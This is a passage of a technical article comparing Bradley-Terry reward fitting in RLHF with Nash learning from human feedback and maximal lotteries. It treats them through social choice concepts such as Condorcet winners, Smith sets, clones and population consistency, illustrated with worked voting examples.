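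Unlike the Borda order, the NLHF solution does not depend on how often the pipeline draws each response, because NLHF takes P(y ≻ z) separately for each pair. Munos and colleagues note that this independence is exact only for a perfect preference model. A real model will be less accurate for pairs that are rare in its training data.

### Many names for one solution

Germain Kreweras first considered maximal lotteries in 1965, and Peter Fishburn studied them in more detail in 1984. Brandl and colleagues list later rediscoveries by economists, mathematicians, political scientists and computer scientists. They also prove that maximal lotteries are the only rule that meets two consistency conditions, one on merging electorates and one on adding similar options.

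Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015) brought the idea to machine learning in *Contextual Dueling Bandits*. They studied systems such as search engines, which can show a user a mixture of two rankings and observe which one the user prefers. Earlier work had usually assumed that one option beats all the others. Dudík and colleagues wanted a target that always exists, and called it the von Neumann winner.

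Some of these versions differ. Kreweras and several later writers used only the winner of each pairwise vote, not the margin. In the 60–70–55 cycle, each response would then get a probability of one third. A developer makes the same change by replacing individual votes with the majority's choice before running NLHF, assuming the labels reflect the majority of the whole population.

### Self-play

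A linear program needs the margin between every pair of responses, and a language model can produce far too many responses to list. Self-play uses samples instead. In the method of Swamy and colleagues, the current policy generates several responses, and a preference model compares them with one another. Each response's reward is its win rate against the rest. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then makes the responses with higher win rates more likely, and the process repeats with fresh samples. In its simplest form, the update is

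π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) · exp(η · M(y, π_t)),

where M(y, π_t) is the average margin of y against a response drawn from the current policy, and η sets the size of the step.

The reward at each step is essentially a Borda score against opponents drawn from the current policy. In self-play these opponents change whenever the policy does, whereas BT fitting on a fixed dataset keeps them the same. In the 60–70–55 cycle, a policy that starts with equal probabilities first moves towards B, which has the highest average win rate. As B becomes more common, A wins more often because it beats B. Once A is common enough, C starts to gain, and then B again. The three responses all win exactly half the time only when A, B and C have probabilities 4/7, 1/7 and 2/7, at which point the rewards give no reason to change the policy.

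The policy may keep circling the maximal lottery without settling on it, but the average of all the policies so far approaches it. Swamy and colleagues prove that after T rounds, the largest expected margin by which any opponent could beat the average shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T, up to constants. It shrinks roughly as 1/T if one option beats all the others by more than they beat each other. Dudík and colleagues had trained two learners against each other. Swamy and colleagues show that one is enough, because two identical learners in a symmetric game would make the same updates.

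In experiments on three-option cycles, self-play came very close to the exact solution for a range of population mixes. Training on a reward model usually led to a policy that gave a single option, even though the reward model was continually updated with new votes. The other experiments used simulated robots, not language models.

Self-play is harder to apply to language models because storing every past policy to average them takes a lot of memory. Munos and colleagues avoid this with Nash-MD, an algorithm in which the policy plays against a mixture of itself and the reference policy. The latest policy converges without averaging, although their proof covers only the game with a KL penalty.

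Munos and colleagues tested the method on text summarisation, with another language model, PaLM 2 Large, as the judge. The best version, which gave the reference policy one eighth of the weight in the blend, beat an RLHF model in 60% of comparisons. Pure self-play won 49% against the same RLHF model, and a policy trained only to beat the reference policy won 15%. They say the experiment was meant to show that the method works in practice, not that it is better than RLHF. The two approaches also relied on different learned models, which may have differed in quality.

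Exploration is another difficulty, because a response that the policy never generates never receives a reward, so training can't show whether it would beat the policy. When Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained a small language model to name a favourite colour from a three-way cycle, self-play produced each colour about a third of the time. But they filled a tenth of each training batch with random colours, which they could do only because they could list all the answers.

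### Leaving the answer to chance

*Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions* (2025) raises the objection that lotteries leave the final choice to chance rather than to the voters' preferences. This seems particularly bad when the votes show a clear winner.

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, if no pairwise vote is tied, NLHF without a penalty always gives the response that beats all the others when there is one, and mixes responses only when there isn't. The winning response is still chosen every time if the others form a cycle. Random dictatorship, which draws a rater at random and uses their favourite response, involves much more chance. If 51 raters put A first and 49 put B first, random dictatorship gives B 49% of the time, while NLHF's policy, a maximal lottery, always gives A.

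How often NLHF would need to mix responses depends on how many there are. Brandl and colleagues say that most real elections seem to have an option that beats all the others. In simulations they cite with 15 voters, such an option existed 98% of the time with three options, but 59% of the time with 50. A language model can give far more than 50 responses to most prompts, so mixing may be fairly common. The mixtures may still contain few responses, since the average lottery in those simulations included fewer than four options, even when there were 30.

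A fixed answer also has a drawback when there is a cycle. In the 60–70–55 example, 60 raters prefer A to B, 70 prefer B to C, and 55 prefer C to A, so whichever response is fixed, a majority would prefer another. Against the lottery, no alternative wins more than half of comparisons on average. If two responses split the raters exactly in half, any fixed choice favours one half arbitrarily.

Brandl and colleagues argue that people will accept a lottery more readily when it is repeated often and the stakes are low. They think a lottery would be very controversial for choosing a president, but suitable for deciding where colleagues have lunch or which song a radio station plays next. Language models answer similar prompts many times, so the responses would appear in roughly the intended proportions across all users. Halpern and colleagues add that sampling from a mixture of policies keeps responses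 varied, which is especially useful in creative work. Language models usually sample their answers anyway, so their responses are partly random even without NLHF.

These replies are convincing for poems and recipes, but less so for advice. Someone who asks once whether to accept a legal settlement gets one draw from the lottery, and it doesn't help them that other users got different answers. They may not know that the raters disagreed. Halpern and colleagues say that the lottery records the unresolved disagreement, but a user can't see that record in a single response. For such questions, showing several answers or explaining the disagreement would probably be better than picking one answer at random.

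### Other ideas named after Nash

NLHF is named after the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing only their own. John Nash also proposed a solution to bargaining problems, the agreement that maximises the product of the parties' gains over what they would get without a deal. Nash welfare applies the same idea to groups by multiplying everyone's utilities. The bargaining solution and Nash welfare both require information about how much each person values each outcome, whereas NLHF uses only votes.

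Suppose 60 raters give y a utility of 1 and z a utility of 0, while the other 40 give y 0 and z 1. If a lottery picks y with probability p, Nash welfare, the product of all the raters' expected utilities, is p^60 × (1 − p)^40, which is highest at p = 0.6. Maximising Nash welfare would therefore pick y 60% of the time, but NLHF would always pick y because y wins the vote. If the 40 raters instead valued y at 0.9, maximising Nash welfare would also pick y every time. NLHF would treat both cases the same because the votes are 60 to 40 in each.

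Other work on language models, such as *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025), evaluates a lottery over possible group statements by each person's expected utility. Although NLHF and Nash welfare are both named after Nash, NLHF has more in common with majority voting.

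## Majority winners: when each method picks the response that beats all others

Majority voting between two responses picks the one with more votes. With three or more, there are several ways to define what the majority wants, and social choice theorists have a standard for each.

The best-known standard is Condorcet consistency, which requires a method to pick the Condorcet winner whenever one exists. A Condorcet winner is a response that beats every other response in the pooled pairwise vote. Pairwise majority consistency applies to methods that rank all the responses, and requires them to return the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, if there is one. Neither standard requires anything when the leading responses form a cycle, but Smith consistency does. The Smith set is the smallest non-empty set of responses that each beat every response outside it, and a Smith-consistent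 method only picks responses from that set. When a Condorcet winner exists, it is the only member of the Smith set, so every Smith-consistent method is also Condorcet consistent.

In the 51/49 example, where 51 raters rank the responses A ≻ B ≻ C and 49 rank them B ≻ C ≻ A, A is the Condorcet winner and the majority ranking is A, B, C. BT fitting puts B first, as the proof of the Borda result showed, and so violates both standards. It even violates a weaker one, majority consistency, which only requires a method to put a response first if more than half of the raters do. Maura-Rivero and colleagues give a smaller example, in which two people rank colours red, green, blue and three rank them blue, red, green. Red gets 7 Borda points and blue gets 6, although three of the five people like blue best. (These failures occur even when every score can vary freely. Linear reward models can also contradict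 majorities, as *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) notes.)

NLHF gives A with probability 1. It doesn't return a ranking, but repeatedly removing the winner and solving the game again, as Lanctot and colleagues do, gives A, then B, then C. This procedure recovers the majority ranking whenever there is one, because the top response is a Condorcet winner, and once that response is removed, the next one becomes the Condorcet winner.

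### Why the Nash policy picks a Condorcet winner

The proof takes only a few lines. Let w be a Condorcet winner, so that M(w, z) > 0 for every other response z. A policy that always gives w never has a negative expected margin, so it is a maximal lottery. Now take any policy p that sometimes gives something else, and let the opponent always give w. The expected margin of p is

V(p, w) = −Σ_{y≠w} p(y) M(w, y),

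which is negative, because at least one p(y) in the sum is positive. So p is not a maximal lottery, and always giving w is the only solution.

This argument doesn't depend on the size of the majorities, so NLHF always picks A, whether A wins by 51 to 49 or by 99 to 1.

This result and its converse make up the theorem from *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* mentioned in the previous section. Without ties, the game has a pure equilibrium (one in which the policy always gives the same response) exactly when there is a Condorcet winner. For the converse, if always giving y is a maximal lottery, then y doesn't lose to any other response, so without ties it must beat them all. When there is no Condorcet winner, the policy has to mix at least three responses. If it mixed only two, one would beat the other, and an opponent who always gave the stronger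 one would beat the policy.

The theorem would be false without its condition on ties. If y and z split the vote evenly and both beat everything else, always giving y is an equilibrium even though y is not a Condorcet winner. Ties cannot occur when the number of raters is odd and each ranks the responses strictly.

### Cycles at the top

The same paper proves that NLHF is Smith consistent. Suppose a policy p gives some probability to responses outside the Smith set. If p never picks a response from inside the set, it loses to any opponent that always does. Otherwise, consider an opponent that picks only from the set, in the same proportions as p. The two break even on average when p picks from inside the set, and p loses on average when it picks from outside. Its expected margin is therefore negative, so p can't be a maximal lottery.

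BT fitting can fail this test too. In a variant of the 51/49 example, three responses, A1, A2 and A3, together take A's place in every rater's ranking. The raters' preferences among the three form a cycle in which A1 beats A2 by 67 to 33, A2 beats A3 by 67 to 33, and A3 beats A1 by 66 to 34. The Smith set is now A1, A2 and A3, since each beats B and C by 51 to 49. NLHF outputs them with probabilities of 34%, 32% and 34%. B still has the highest Borda score, at 0.62 against 0.51 for A1, so BT fitting ranks B first even though it loses to three of the other four responses.

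The Nash policy doesn't always use the whole Smith set. In one example from the paper, four responses form a cycle and every pairwise vote splits two to one. Three of them also form a smaller cycle, and the fourth beats one of those three but loses to the other two. The policy chooses each of the first three with probability one third and never chooses the fourth, which would win only 44% of votes against that mixture.

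### How exact the preference model has to be

Developers run NLHF on a learned preference model, whose predictions may be distorted, and they could also choose a different payoff on purpose. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, study both possibilities by replacing P(y ≻ z) in the game with Ψ(P(y ≻ z)), where Ψ can be any function. Standard NLHF uses Ψ(t) = t. Assuming that no pair ties, they work out which functions preserve the majority properties:

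| Property | Condition on Ψ |
|---|---|
| Condorcet consistency | Ψ(t) < Ψ(½) when t < ½, and Ψ(t) ≥ Ψ(½) when t > ½ |
| Smith consistency | Ψ(t) < Ψ(½) when t < ½, and Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(½) for every t |

The condition for Smith consistency applies to functions that are continuous at ½. Some functions that are discontinuous there also give Smith consistency, such as a payoff that depends only on which response won.

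To see why the condition for Condorcet consistency is enough, suppose w is the Condorcet winner. The first player can earn at least Ψ(½) against any opponent by always giving w, so the equilibrium payoff is at least Ψ(½). If the first player uses any other policy, the second player can keep the payoff below Ψ(½) by giving w. The first player must therefore always give w in equilibrium. This result holds even if the preference model overestimates or underestimates every majority, as long as it puts each pair on the correct side of one half and treats a response as tied with itself.

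The log-odds function, Ψ(t) = log(t / (1 − t)), meets both conditions. If the votes follow a BT model, the log-odds of y beating z equal r(y) − r(z), and the game reduces to maximising the reward, as in RLHF. If they don't, the game is still Smith consistent. So RLHF misses Condorcet winners because BT fitting compresses all the pairwise results into one score per response, not because it uses the logistic function. In the 60–70–55 cycle from the previous section, the log-odds game gives A, B and C probabilities of 58%, 14% and 28%, almost the same as NLHF's 57%, 14% and 29%.

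Smith consistency also requires the predictions for y against z and for z against y to add up to 1. Shi and colleagues warn that several preference models in use, including that of Munos and colleagues, don't guarantee this. Without it, NLHF can pick a response that loses to every other. Suppose A, B and C form a cycle in which each win is by 70 to 30, and D loses to all three by 51 to 49. NLHF should never give D. But if the model predicts 60% when the winner of a pair in the cycle comes first and 30% when the loser does, while predicting D's results correctly, then A, B and C each appear to win only (50 + 60 + 30) / 3 = 46.7% of votes against an even mixture of the three. D appears to win 49% against that mixture and does no worse against anything else, so the trained policy gives D every time. Averaging the predictions from the two orders would fix the problem by changing them to 65% and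 35%.

Random error is harder to deal with than distortion, because it can move the estimated preference for a close pair to the wrong side of one half. Even with independent votes on a single pair, a developer would need about 10,000 of them before a 51% majority was two standard errors from a tie. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) suggests that preference models may be more prone to such errors than reward models. In its example, each of K responses has a true score, and the developer collects the same number of votes on every pair. A reward model can combine the votes from all K − 1 comparisons that involve a response. An unrestricted preference model estimates each pair separately, so the upper bound on its error is larger by a factor of about √K. The example favours reward models by assuming that true scores exist. In the 51/49 example they don't, and a reward model would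 still rank B above A with unlimited votes. NLHF would get the order right with enough data, but at realistic sample sizes its choice between A and B would be close to random.

### Should the majority winner win?

In the 51/49 example, NLHF gives 49 raters their last choice every time, even though no rater ranks B last. Borda and Condorcet disagreed about such cases in the eighteenth century, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* describes the debate as still unsettled.

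The case for B is that it is an acceptable compromise. Choosing B instead of A gives 51 raters a response one place lower in their ranking and 49 raters a response two places higher. A's majority is also fragile. If two of A's supporters adopted the other group's ranking, B would become the Condorcet winner, and NLHF would switch from always giving A to always giving B, while the fitted BT scores would barely change. NLHF's switch is hard to justify when the votes are only a sample of what users think.

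Places in a ranking don't measure how much people care, which weakens this argument. The 49 raters might find all three responses nearly equally good, while the 51 might strongly prefer A. Under Borda's rule, C's position between B and A counts as a sign that the 49 strongly prefer B to A, but C may be there for unrelated reasons. C's presence also determines how large a majority A needs. If the pipeline draws all three responses equally often, A ranks first under BT fitting only if more than two thirds of raters are in A's group. With eight responses like C instead of one, A would need more than 90%. But if the pipeline draws C rarely enough, as noted earlier, 51 supporters are enough. BT fitting is therefore not a reliable way to make the model compromise.

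Supporters of majority rule can point out that most raters would vote against replacing A with any other response. *Copeland Dueling Bandits* (2015), a paper on learning from pairwise comparisons, argues that there is good reason to insist on choosing a Condorcet winner because it is preferred to every alternative. If A and B were the only responses, few people would object to A winning by 51 to 49. It is hard to see why adding C, which every rater considers worse than B, should make B the winner.

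Donald Saari has made what the Stanford entry considers the most persuasive argument against always choosing the Condorcet winner. It uses an example of Condorcet's own, with 81 voters:

| Ranking | Voters | Left after cancelling |
|---|---|---|
| A ≻ B ≻ C | 30 | 20 |
| A ≻ C ≻ B | 1 | 0 |
| B ≻ A ≻ C | 29 | 28 |
| B ≻ C ≻ A | 10 | 0 |
| C ≻ A ≻ B | 10 | 0 |
| C ≻ B ≻ A | 1 | 0 |

A beats B by 41 to 40 and C by 60 to 21, so A is the Condorcet winner. B wins the Borda count with 109 points to A's 101. Saari notices that ten voters hold each of the rankings A ≻ B ≻ C, B ≻ C ≻ A and C ≻ A ≻ B. Each option comes first, second and third equally often among these 30 voters, so it seems natural to let their opinions cancel out. Three more voters, one for each of the other rankings, cancel in the same way. The remaining 48 voters prefer B to A by 28 to 20. Removing the balanced groups would change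 NLHF's choice from A to B, while the Borda count picks B either way. Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki later proved that no Condorcet-consistent voting method can ignore balanced groups in every case.

But it is disputed whether balanced groups cancel. Two thirds of the 30 voters prefer A to B, and a supporter of majority rule can reasonably count that as evidence about A and B. Risse (2005), in *Why the count de Borda cannot beat the Marquis de Condorcet*, argues that Saari's objections to majority rule and his case for Borda both fail, but doubts that either side has arguments that could convince the other. Either way, Saari's argument doesn't apply to the 51/49 example, because nobody there ranks the responses C ≻ A ≻ B, so there is no balanced group to remove.

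Changing the points scale wouldn't make A win either. Among the 81 voters, A has 31 first places and 39 second places, while B has 39 and 31, so A can outscore B only if second place is worth more than first. Peter Fishburn generalised this in 1974, proving that for any number of candidates above two, there are elections in which every scoring rule places all but one of the other candidates above the Condorcet winner.

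Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that, with four or more candidates, every Condorcet-consistent voting method sometimes gives people a better result if they stay at home than if they vote. The theorem covers methods that pick winners without randomizing, so it does not automatically apply to NLHF, which may return a lottery.

When raters split 51 to 49, the case for B seems stronger the more a bad answer hurts the people who dislike it. A margin of two raters in a hundred is weak evidence of which response most users would prefer, and almost half of the raters rank A last of the three. If A's group had 60 raters, the choice would be much less clear, but BT fitting would still put B first.

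The two methods often agree, and *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* (2026) gives a condition under which they must. The condition, strong stochastic transitivity, requires that if x beats y and y beats z, then x beats z by at least the larger of those two margins. A Condorcet winner w then does at least as well as any other response y against every opponent z. If y beats z, w beats z by at least as much, and if y loses to z, w does better because it beats z. So w also has the highest Borda score when the pipeline draws all responses equally often. The 51/49 example breaks the condition. A beats B and B beats C by 100 to 0, so A would have to beat C by 100 to 0 as well, but it wins by only 51 to 49.

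### One vote per pair

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, argue that standard RLHF respects majorities in practice. Their central assumption is that exactly one rater compares each pair of distinct responses to a prompt. Different raters may judge different pairs, and the votes may form a cycle even if they all come from one person. They call this assumption mild and empirically plausible, because asking a second rater about each pair would double the cost. They prove that BT fitting satisfies both pairwise majority consistency and Condorcet consistency under this assumption.

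This happens because every recorded win rate is now either 0 or 1. The Borda score of a response therefore counts the comparisons it won, and a response that won all of them must come first. But the "majority" on each pair is a single vote, so the theorem guarantees only that the reward model ranks first a response that won all its recorded comparisons. A majority of the raters may not prefer that response to each of the others.

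The 51/49 example shows how much this matters. Suppose the developer draws one rater at random for each of the three pairs. B always beats C, and the other two votes can go either way:

| Votes on A | Chance | Order of BT scores |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B and C | 26% | A, B, C |
| A beats B, loses to C | 25% | all equal |
| A loses to B, beats C | 25% | B, A, C |
| A loses to B and C | 24% | B, C, A |

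The fit needs a small penalty on large scores because some responses never lose. In each case the reward model agrees with the sampled votes, as the theorem guarantees. But A, which most raters prefer to both alternatives, comes first only 26% of the time, while B comes first 49%. If a single rater judges all three pairs, the fit reproduces that rater's ranking, so A comes first 51% of the time. This setup is closer to the OpenAI procedure that Xiao and colleagues cite, in which a labeller ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt.

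A real reward model also learns from many prompts at once. Suppose similar versions of A, B and C appear in 10,000 prompts, with one vote per pair on each, and the model gives every version of a response the same score. Its total loss is then the same as if all the votes concerned a single prompt, so BT fitting again returns the Borda order and puts B first, even though about 51% of the votes between A and B favour A. The theorem applies only if the model can score each prompt's responses separately, and a reward model that did so would have learned nothing it could use on new prompts.

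The assumption that only one person judges each pair also makes every pair's vote unanimous. If the three votes on a prompt form a cycle, BT fitting gives all three responses equal scores, so Xiao and colleagues conclude that it can violate unanimity under this assumption. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites their main theorem as conditional on a single evaluator for each comparison.

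The theorem doesn't connect the reward model to what most people want, so it is weak support for Xiao and colleagues' claim that it explains why RLHF works well. They concede that the property is "largely incidental", a by-product of tight labelling budgets. For pairs judged by several raters, they recommend training on the majority's choice, which turns BT fitting into the Copeland rule. They prove that, given complete rankings from every rater, this version satisfies unanimity, majority, pairwise majority and Condorcet consistency. However, small panels approximate complete rankings poorly, as the section on BT fitting showed.

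Some common ways of cleaning data put A at a further disadvantage. Ghafouri and colleagues note that developers often filter out or downweight items on which raters disagree. In the 51/49 example, this would remove or downweight both comparisons that A wins, while the unanimous vote for B over C would keep its full weight.

### Pooled votes and counted raters

In the examples so far, each rater always votes the same way on a given pair, so a response that wins 51% of votes is preferred by 51% of raters. The theorem about pure equilibria also assumes that every rater has a strict ranking. Real raters are less consistent, so a response can win most of the votes without being the one most raters prefer.

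Suppose 60% of raters prefer y to z, but only weakly, so that each of them chooses y 55% of the time. The other 40% strongly prefer z and choose it 95% of the time. The pooled preference probability is

P(y ≻ z) = 0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.35.

Response y wins only 35% of votes against z, although 60% of raters prefer y. BT fitting gives z the higher score, and NLHF always picks z. Both results follow from the pooled votes, which don't show that most raters prefer y.

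The discrepancy arises because the two groups differ in how consistently they vote. If every rater chose their preferred response with the same probability c, and a share s of raters preferred y, then

P(y ≻ z) − ½ = (2c − 1)(s − ½).

If c is above one half, the two sides have the same sign whenever s differs from one half, so the majority of votes agrees with the majority of raters. Evenly spread noise makes a majority look smaller but doesn't reverse it.

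Counting raters isn't obviously better than pooling their votes. If people vote more consistently when they care more, pooling gives extra weight to strong preferences, which a simple majority of raters can't do. In the example, this protects a minority with a strong preference from a majority with a weak one. But consistency may also reflect how carefully people read, or how easily one group can tell the responses apart. Halpern and colleagues point out that very different populations can produce the same pooled win rates, so a developer can't tell from those rates which explanation is right.

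Asking the same raters repeatedly would eventually reveal which response most of them prefer. But if the developer asked each rater about the pair three times and counted only the answer they gave most often, y would still win only 35% of the votes. It would take about 90 repetitions per rater for y to win a majority.

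## Duplicate responses and merged groups of raters

In the 51/49 example, BT fitting ranks B first only because C is on the list. C is a different answer from B, but a reworded copy of B can have the same effect.

Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer A to B. With only these two responses, BT fitting ranks A first and NLHF always gives A. The developer then adds B′, a paraphrase of B that everyone finds slightly worse, so 60 raters rank the responses A ≻ B ≻ B′ and 40 rank them B ≻ B′ ≻ A. Against the other two responses, the average win rates are:

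- A: (0.6 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.6
- B: (0.4 + 1.0) / 2 = 0.7
- B′: (0.4 + 0.0) / 2 = 0.2

BT fitting now puts B first, even though no rater has changed their mind about A and B. With A's score set to 0, B scores 0.31 and B′ scores −1.24, which implies that B beats A 58% of the time. NLHF still always outputs A, because A beats both versions of B by 60 to 40.

B gains because beating a slightly worse paraphrase counts as much as beating a terrible answer. The gain depends on how reliably raters notice the difference. If a share s of votes favours B over B′, B's average is (0.4 + s) / 2, which exceeds A's only when s is above 0.8. With k such paraphrases, B needs more than 0.6 + 0.2/k of the votes against each to overtake A, or more than 65% when there are four. If raters can't tell the versions apart, B never overtakes A.

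### Clones and irrelevant alternatives

B and B′ are clones because every rater ranks them next to each other. Clones don't have to be equally good. Cloning-consistency, which Nicolaus Tideman proposed in 1987, requires that adding or removing clones of a response never changes the probability of any response outside the set of clones. Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025) report in *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* that Tideman once won a grade-school election after nominating his opponent's best friend.

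Tideman's trick works under plurality, where similar candidates split their supporters' votes. In Oregon's 1934 election for governor, the Democrat Charles Martin won with 116,677 votes, although two Republicans together received 182,442 (95,519 and 86,923). Under Borda's rule, an inferior clone helps the original instead, as B′ helped B.

Cloning-consistency doesn't determine which of the clones should win, but composition-consistency, a stronger condition from 1996, does. If a rule gives the versions of B a total probability of p, and would choose B itself with probability q if only those versions were available, composition-consistency requires it to give B a probability of p × q.

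Instant runoff meets the weaker condition but not the stronger one. Berker and colleagues show this with 12 voters:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 3 | A1 ≻ A2 ≻ B ≻ C |
| 2 | A2 ≻ A1 ≻ B ≻ C |
| 4 | B ≻ C ≻ A2 ≻ A1 |
| 3 | C ≻ A2 ≻ A1 ≻ B |

Instant runoff eliminates A2 first and C second, and A1 then beats B by 8 to 4, even though nine of the twelve voters prefer A2 to A1. The maximal lottery gives A2 half the probability, C a third, B a sixth and A1 none. For a language model, cloning-consistency protects the choice between different answers, and composition-consistency also protects the choice between wordings of the same answer.

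Independence of irrelevant alternatives applies to any additional response, not just clones, but the name has two meanings. In Arrow's theorem, it requires that the order of two options depend only on how people compare those two. John Nash used the same name in 1950 for the condition that removing options that weren't chosen must not change the choice, and Brandl and colleagues warn against confusing the two. Instant runoff violates Nash's condition too, even though it is cloning-consistent. Among the 23 raters in the first section, it elects A, but without B, C would beat A by 15 to 8.

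BT fitting violates both versions, since removing B′ reverses the order of A and B and changes the winner. Lanctot and colleagues list independence of irrelevant alternatives among the properties of maximal lotteries, which is correct for Nash's version. A lottery that loses to nothing on the full list also loses to nothing on any shorter list that still includes every response the lottery uses. But removing a response the lottery uses can change the other probabilities. In the 60–70–55 cycle, removing C raises A from 57% to 100% and lowers B from 14% to zero, although no rater has changed their mind about A and B.

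### Why training data contain near-duplicates

Elections rarely have many near-identical candidates, but sampled model outputs are often near-identical. Halpern and colleagues explain that a model tends to concentrate its probability on a few answers and styles. If a developer samples twenty responses to a prompt, many may give the same answer with different wording, order or length. The number of versions of each answer then depends on what the model tends to generate and how the developer filters it, as well as on what people prefer.

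Leaderboards have a similar problem, because a company can release several slightly different versions of one model. Lanctot and colleagues give an example using Elo, the chess rating system, which uses the same logistic formula as BT fitting. Agent A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. With one copy of each agent, the fitted scores imply that A beats C about 78% of the time. With ten copies of B, this falls to 63%, because most comparisons now involve B, and fitting them better makes the estimate for A against C less accurate. The order stays the same, but the gap between A and C shrinks, and this would also affect a policy trained by RLHF.

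A developer can merge exact copies before training. Near-copies are harder to handle because any cut-off for merging them creates a jump in the count. Two responses just inside the cut-off count as one, but would count as two if they were slightly less similar.

### A clone-robust version of Bradley-Terry fitting

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, propose a standard that avoids a cut-off. They represent each response as a point in space, for example by using an embedding, a list of numbers that a model computes from the text. A training method is robust to approximate clones if, for every tolerance δ > 0, there is a distance ε > 0 such that adding a response y′ within ε of an existing response y always has these results:

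- The scores of y and y′ differ by at most δ.
- No existing response's score changes by more than δ.

The standard applies when the recorded win rates match those of the population. Otherwise, votes on a near-copy might provide useful new information.

Standard BT fitting fails even when the copy is exact. In the counterexample of Procaccia and colleagues, A beats B 64% of the time, B beats C 64% of the time, and C beats A 55% of the time. Adding an exact copy of C changes the Borda scores (counting each response's comparison with itself as a tie) as follows:

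| Response | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.535 |
| C | 0.47 | 0.48 |

Adding a copy of C moves B into first place, because B does well against C and is now compared with two Cs. Before the copy is added, the maximal lottery gives about 42% to A, 15% to B and 42% to C. Afterwards, C and its copy share C's 42%.

To repair BT fitting, Procaccia and colleagues give each response a weight w(y) and minimise

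L_w(r) = −Σ_y Σ_z w(y) w(z) P(y ≻ z) log σ(r(y) − r(z)) + (λ/2) Σ_y w(y) r(y)².

The weight w(y) is the chance that y is the nearest candidate to a random point in the space of possible responses, so responses in crowded areas get small weights. Suppose the space is a unit square with three candidates at the corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). Their weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a fourth candidate at (0.9, 1), close to the third, changes the first two weights to 0.34 and 0.24, and the last two candidates share the remaining 0.42.

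The weighted loss ranks responses by their Borda scores, computed with w in place of the sampling probabilities q. In the cycle above, if C and its copy split C's original weight, the scores return to their earlier values. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the method is robust to approximate clones if each rater's utility changes only gradually with distance.

That assumption excludes the paraphrase example. Under their model, a rater who finds B only slightly better than B′ would choose each about half the time, but here all 100 raters choose B. If A has a weight of ½ and the two versions of B have ¼ each, the weighted Borda scores are 0.55 for A, 0.575 for B and 0.325 for B′, so B still comes first. The weights help when raters can barely tell the copies apart, but may not help when everyone consistently finds one copy a little worse.

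The result also depends on how the developer measures similarity. An embedding may place two sentences close together when they differ only by the word "not", although raters would judge them very differently. An unusual response gets a large weight because few others are near it. In the 51/49 example, C's weight alone decides whether A or B ranks first, so the choice of embedding could decide it too. Halpern and colleagues say the method moves the burden from finding duplicates to specifying when responses count as close.

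Procaccia and colleagues tested their method on the prompt "Describe Paris". GPT-4o mini wrote the responses and simulated three types of rater, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Adding near-copies to the data changed the topic with the highest average score under standard BT fitting from romance to art. Under the weighted loss, the average scores stayed about the same. The researchers designed the test to show the problem, and they say that ordinary descriptions of Paris may not divide so neatly into topics. The test therefore doesn't show how often near-copies distort real reward models.

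### Near-copies and maximal lotteries

A maximal lottery needs no measure of similarity to handle exact clones. Let p be a maximal lottery for a list with only one version of B, and let q be a maximal lottery for the versions of B alone. Give each version c the probability p(B) × q(c). Against any response outside the clones, the new lottery has the same expected margin as p. Against a version c, its expected margin is

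V(p, B) + p(B) · V(q, c).

Neither term is negative, so the new lottery is also maximal.

Many inexact copies are harmless too. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) considers copies that do no better than the original against any opponent. Replacing such a copy with the original never lowers a lottery's expected margin, so adding these copies leaves the probabilities of the other responses unchanged, as long as there was only one maximal lottery to begin with.

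A near-copy that does slightly better against some opponent can change the lottery completely. Suppose A beats B by 501 votes to 499, so NLHF always gives A. The developer then adds a near-copy of B that beats both A and B by 501 to 499. NLHF now always gives the near-copy, although it gets only two more votes out of 1,000 against A than B does.

When the margins are wider, a near-copy has much less effect. In the 60–70–55 cycle, suppose a new version of B loses to A by 59 to 41 instead of 60 to 40, and otherwise does as well as B. The new version replaces B in the lottery with a probability of 15%, compared with B's 14%. A's probability rises from 57% to 59%, and C's falls from 29% to 26%.

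If there was only one maximal lottery before, the effect of a near-copy shrinks to nothing as the copy approaches the original. Halpern and colleagues nevertheless say that near-copies can affect the lottery however close they are. Both statements are true, because whatever difference between copies a developer decides to ignore, A's lead over B could be smaller still. The jump comes from NLHF's treatment of narrow majorities, and the new version really does beat A. (All of this assumes no KL penalty, which changes how NLHF treats clones.)

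### Combining groups of raters

Developers may also combine votes from separate groups, such as raters in two countries. Population-consistency requires that if both groups would choose the same result separately, they also choose it when combined. Without this property, a developer could change the outcome by splitting the raters into groups and accepting the result the groups agree on.

Borda's rule is population-consistent because a response's score in the combined population is a weighted average of its scores in the two groups. If y has the highest score in both groups, it also has the highest score in the combined population.

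BT fitting inherits this property only if both groups judge the pairs in the same proportions. Suppose group 1 mostly compares A with C, while group 2 mostly compares B with C:

| | A's wins against C | B's wins against C |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 60% of 900 votes | 55% of 100 votes |
| Group 2 | 90% of 100 votes | 85% of 900 votes |
| Combined | 63% of 1,000 votes | 82% of 1,000 votes |

If these are the only votes, a separate BT fit for each group ranks A first, but a fit to the combined votes ranks B first. B appears stronger because most of its votes come from the group that dislikes C more.

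Maximal lotteries are population-consistent for a similar reason to Borda's rule. A lottery's expected margin against any response in the combined population is a weighted average of its margins in the two groups, so it can't be negative if neither group's margin is. Uneven sampling can break this guarantee when the lottery mixes responses. But if one response beats every other in both groups, it also beats them all in the combined votes, however unevenly the groups judged the pairs.

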